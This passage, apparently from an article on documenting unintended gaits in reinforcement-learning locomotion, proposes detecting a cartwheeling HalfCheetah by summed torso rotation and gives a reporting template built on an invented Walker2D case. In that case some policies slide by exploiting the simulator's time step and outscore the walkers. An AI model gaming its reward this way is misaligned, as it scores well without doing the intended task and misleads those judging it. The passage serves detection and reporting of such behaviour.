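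A cartwheel is even easier to measure. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), a study of trained HalfCheetah policies, lists the torso's angle and rotation speed among the task's 17 observed values. A running cheetah's torso rocks back and forth, so its rotations cancel out over an episode, while those of a cartwheeling cheetah add up. At 10 metres per second for 50 seconds, a cheetah that turned over once every 5 metres would complete 100 turns. A rule such as "more than ten full turns in one direction" would separate the two gaits without anyone watching a video.

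### A reporting template

The right-hand column describes an invented slide in Walker2D.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviour, written down before training | Walk or run on alternating feet |
| Gait, defined by a measurement | Moves faster than 1 m/s with both feet on the floor for 90% of the episode |
| Task, engine and changed options | Walker2d-v5, MuJoCo 3.11.0, default options |
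| Reward | Formula, plus a log of every term for one episode |
| Algorithm and settings | PPO, link to the exact code, default settings, no tuning |
| Runs | 20 seeds chosen in advance, none excluded |
| Frequency | 4 of 20 slid (20%, interval 6 to 44%) |
| Scores by gait | Sliders averaged 6,500 points, the others 4,100 |
| Saved files | All 20 policies, input scaling, starting poses and one list of actions |
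| Test of the cause | Halving the time step cut the speed from 6 to 1 m/s in all four sliders |
| Choice of clip | The fastest of the four sliders |
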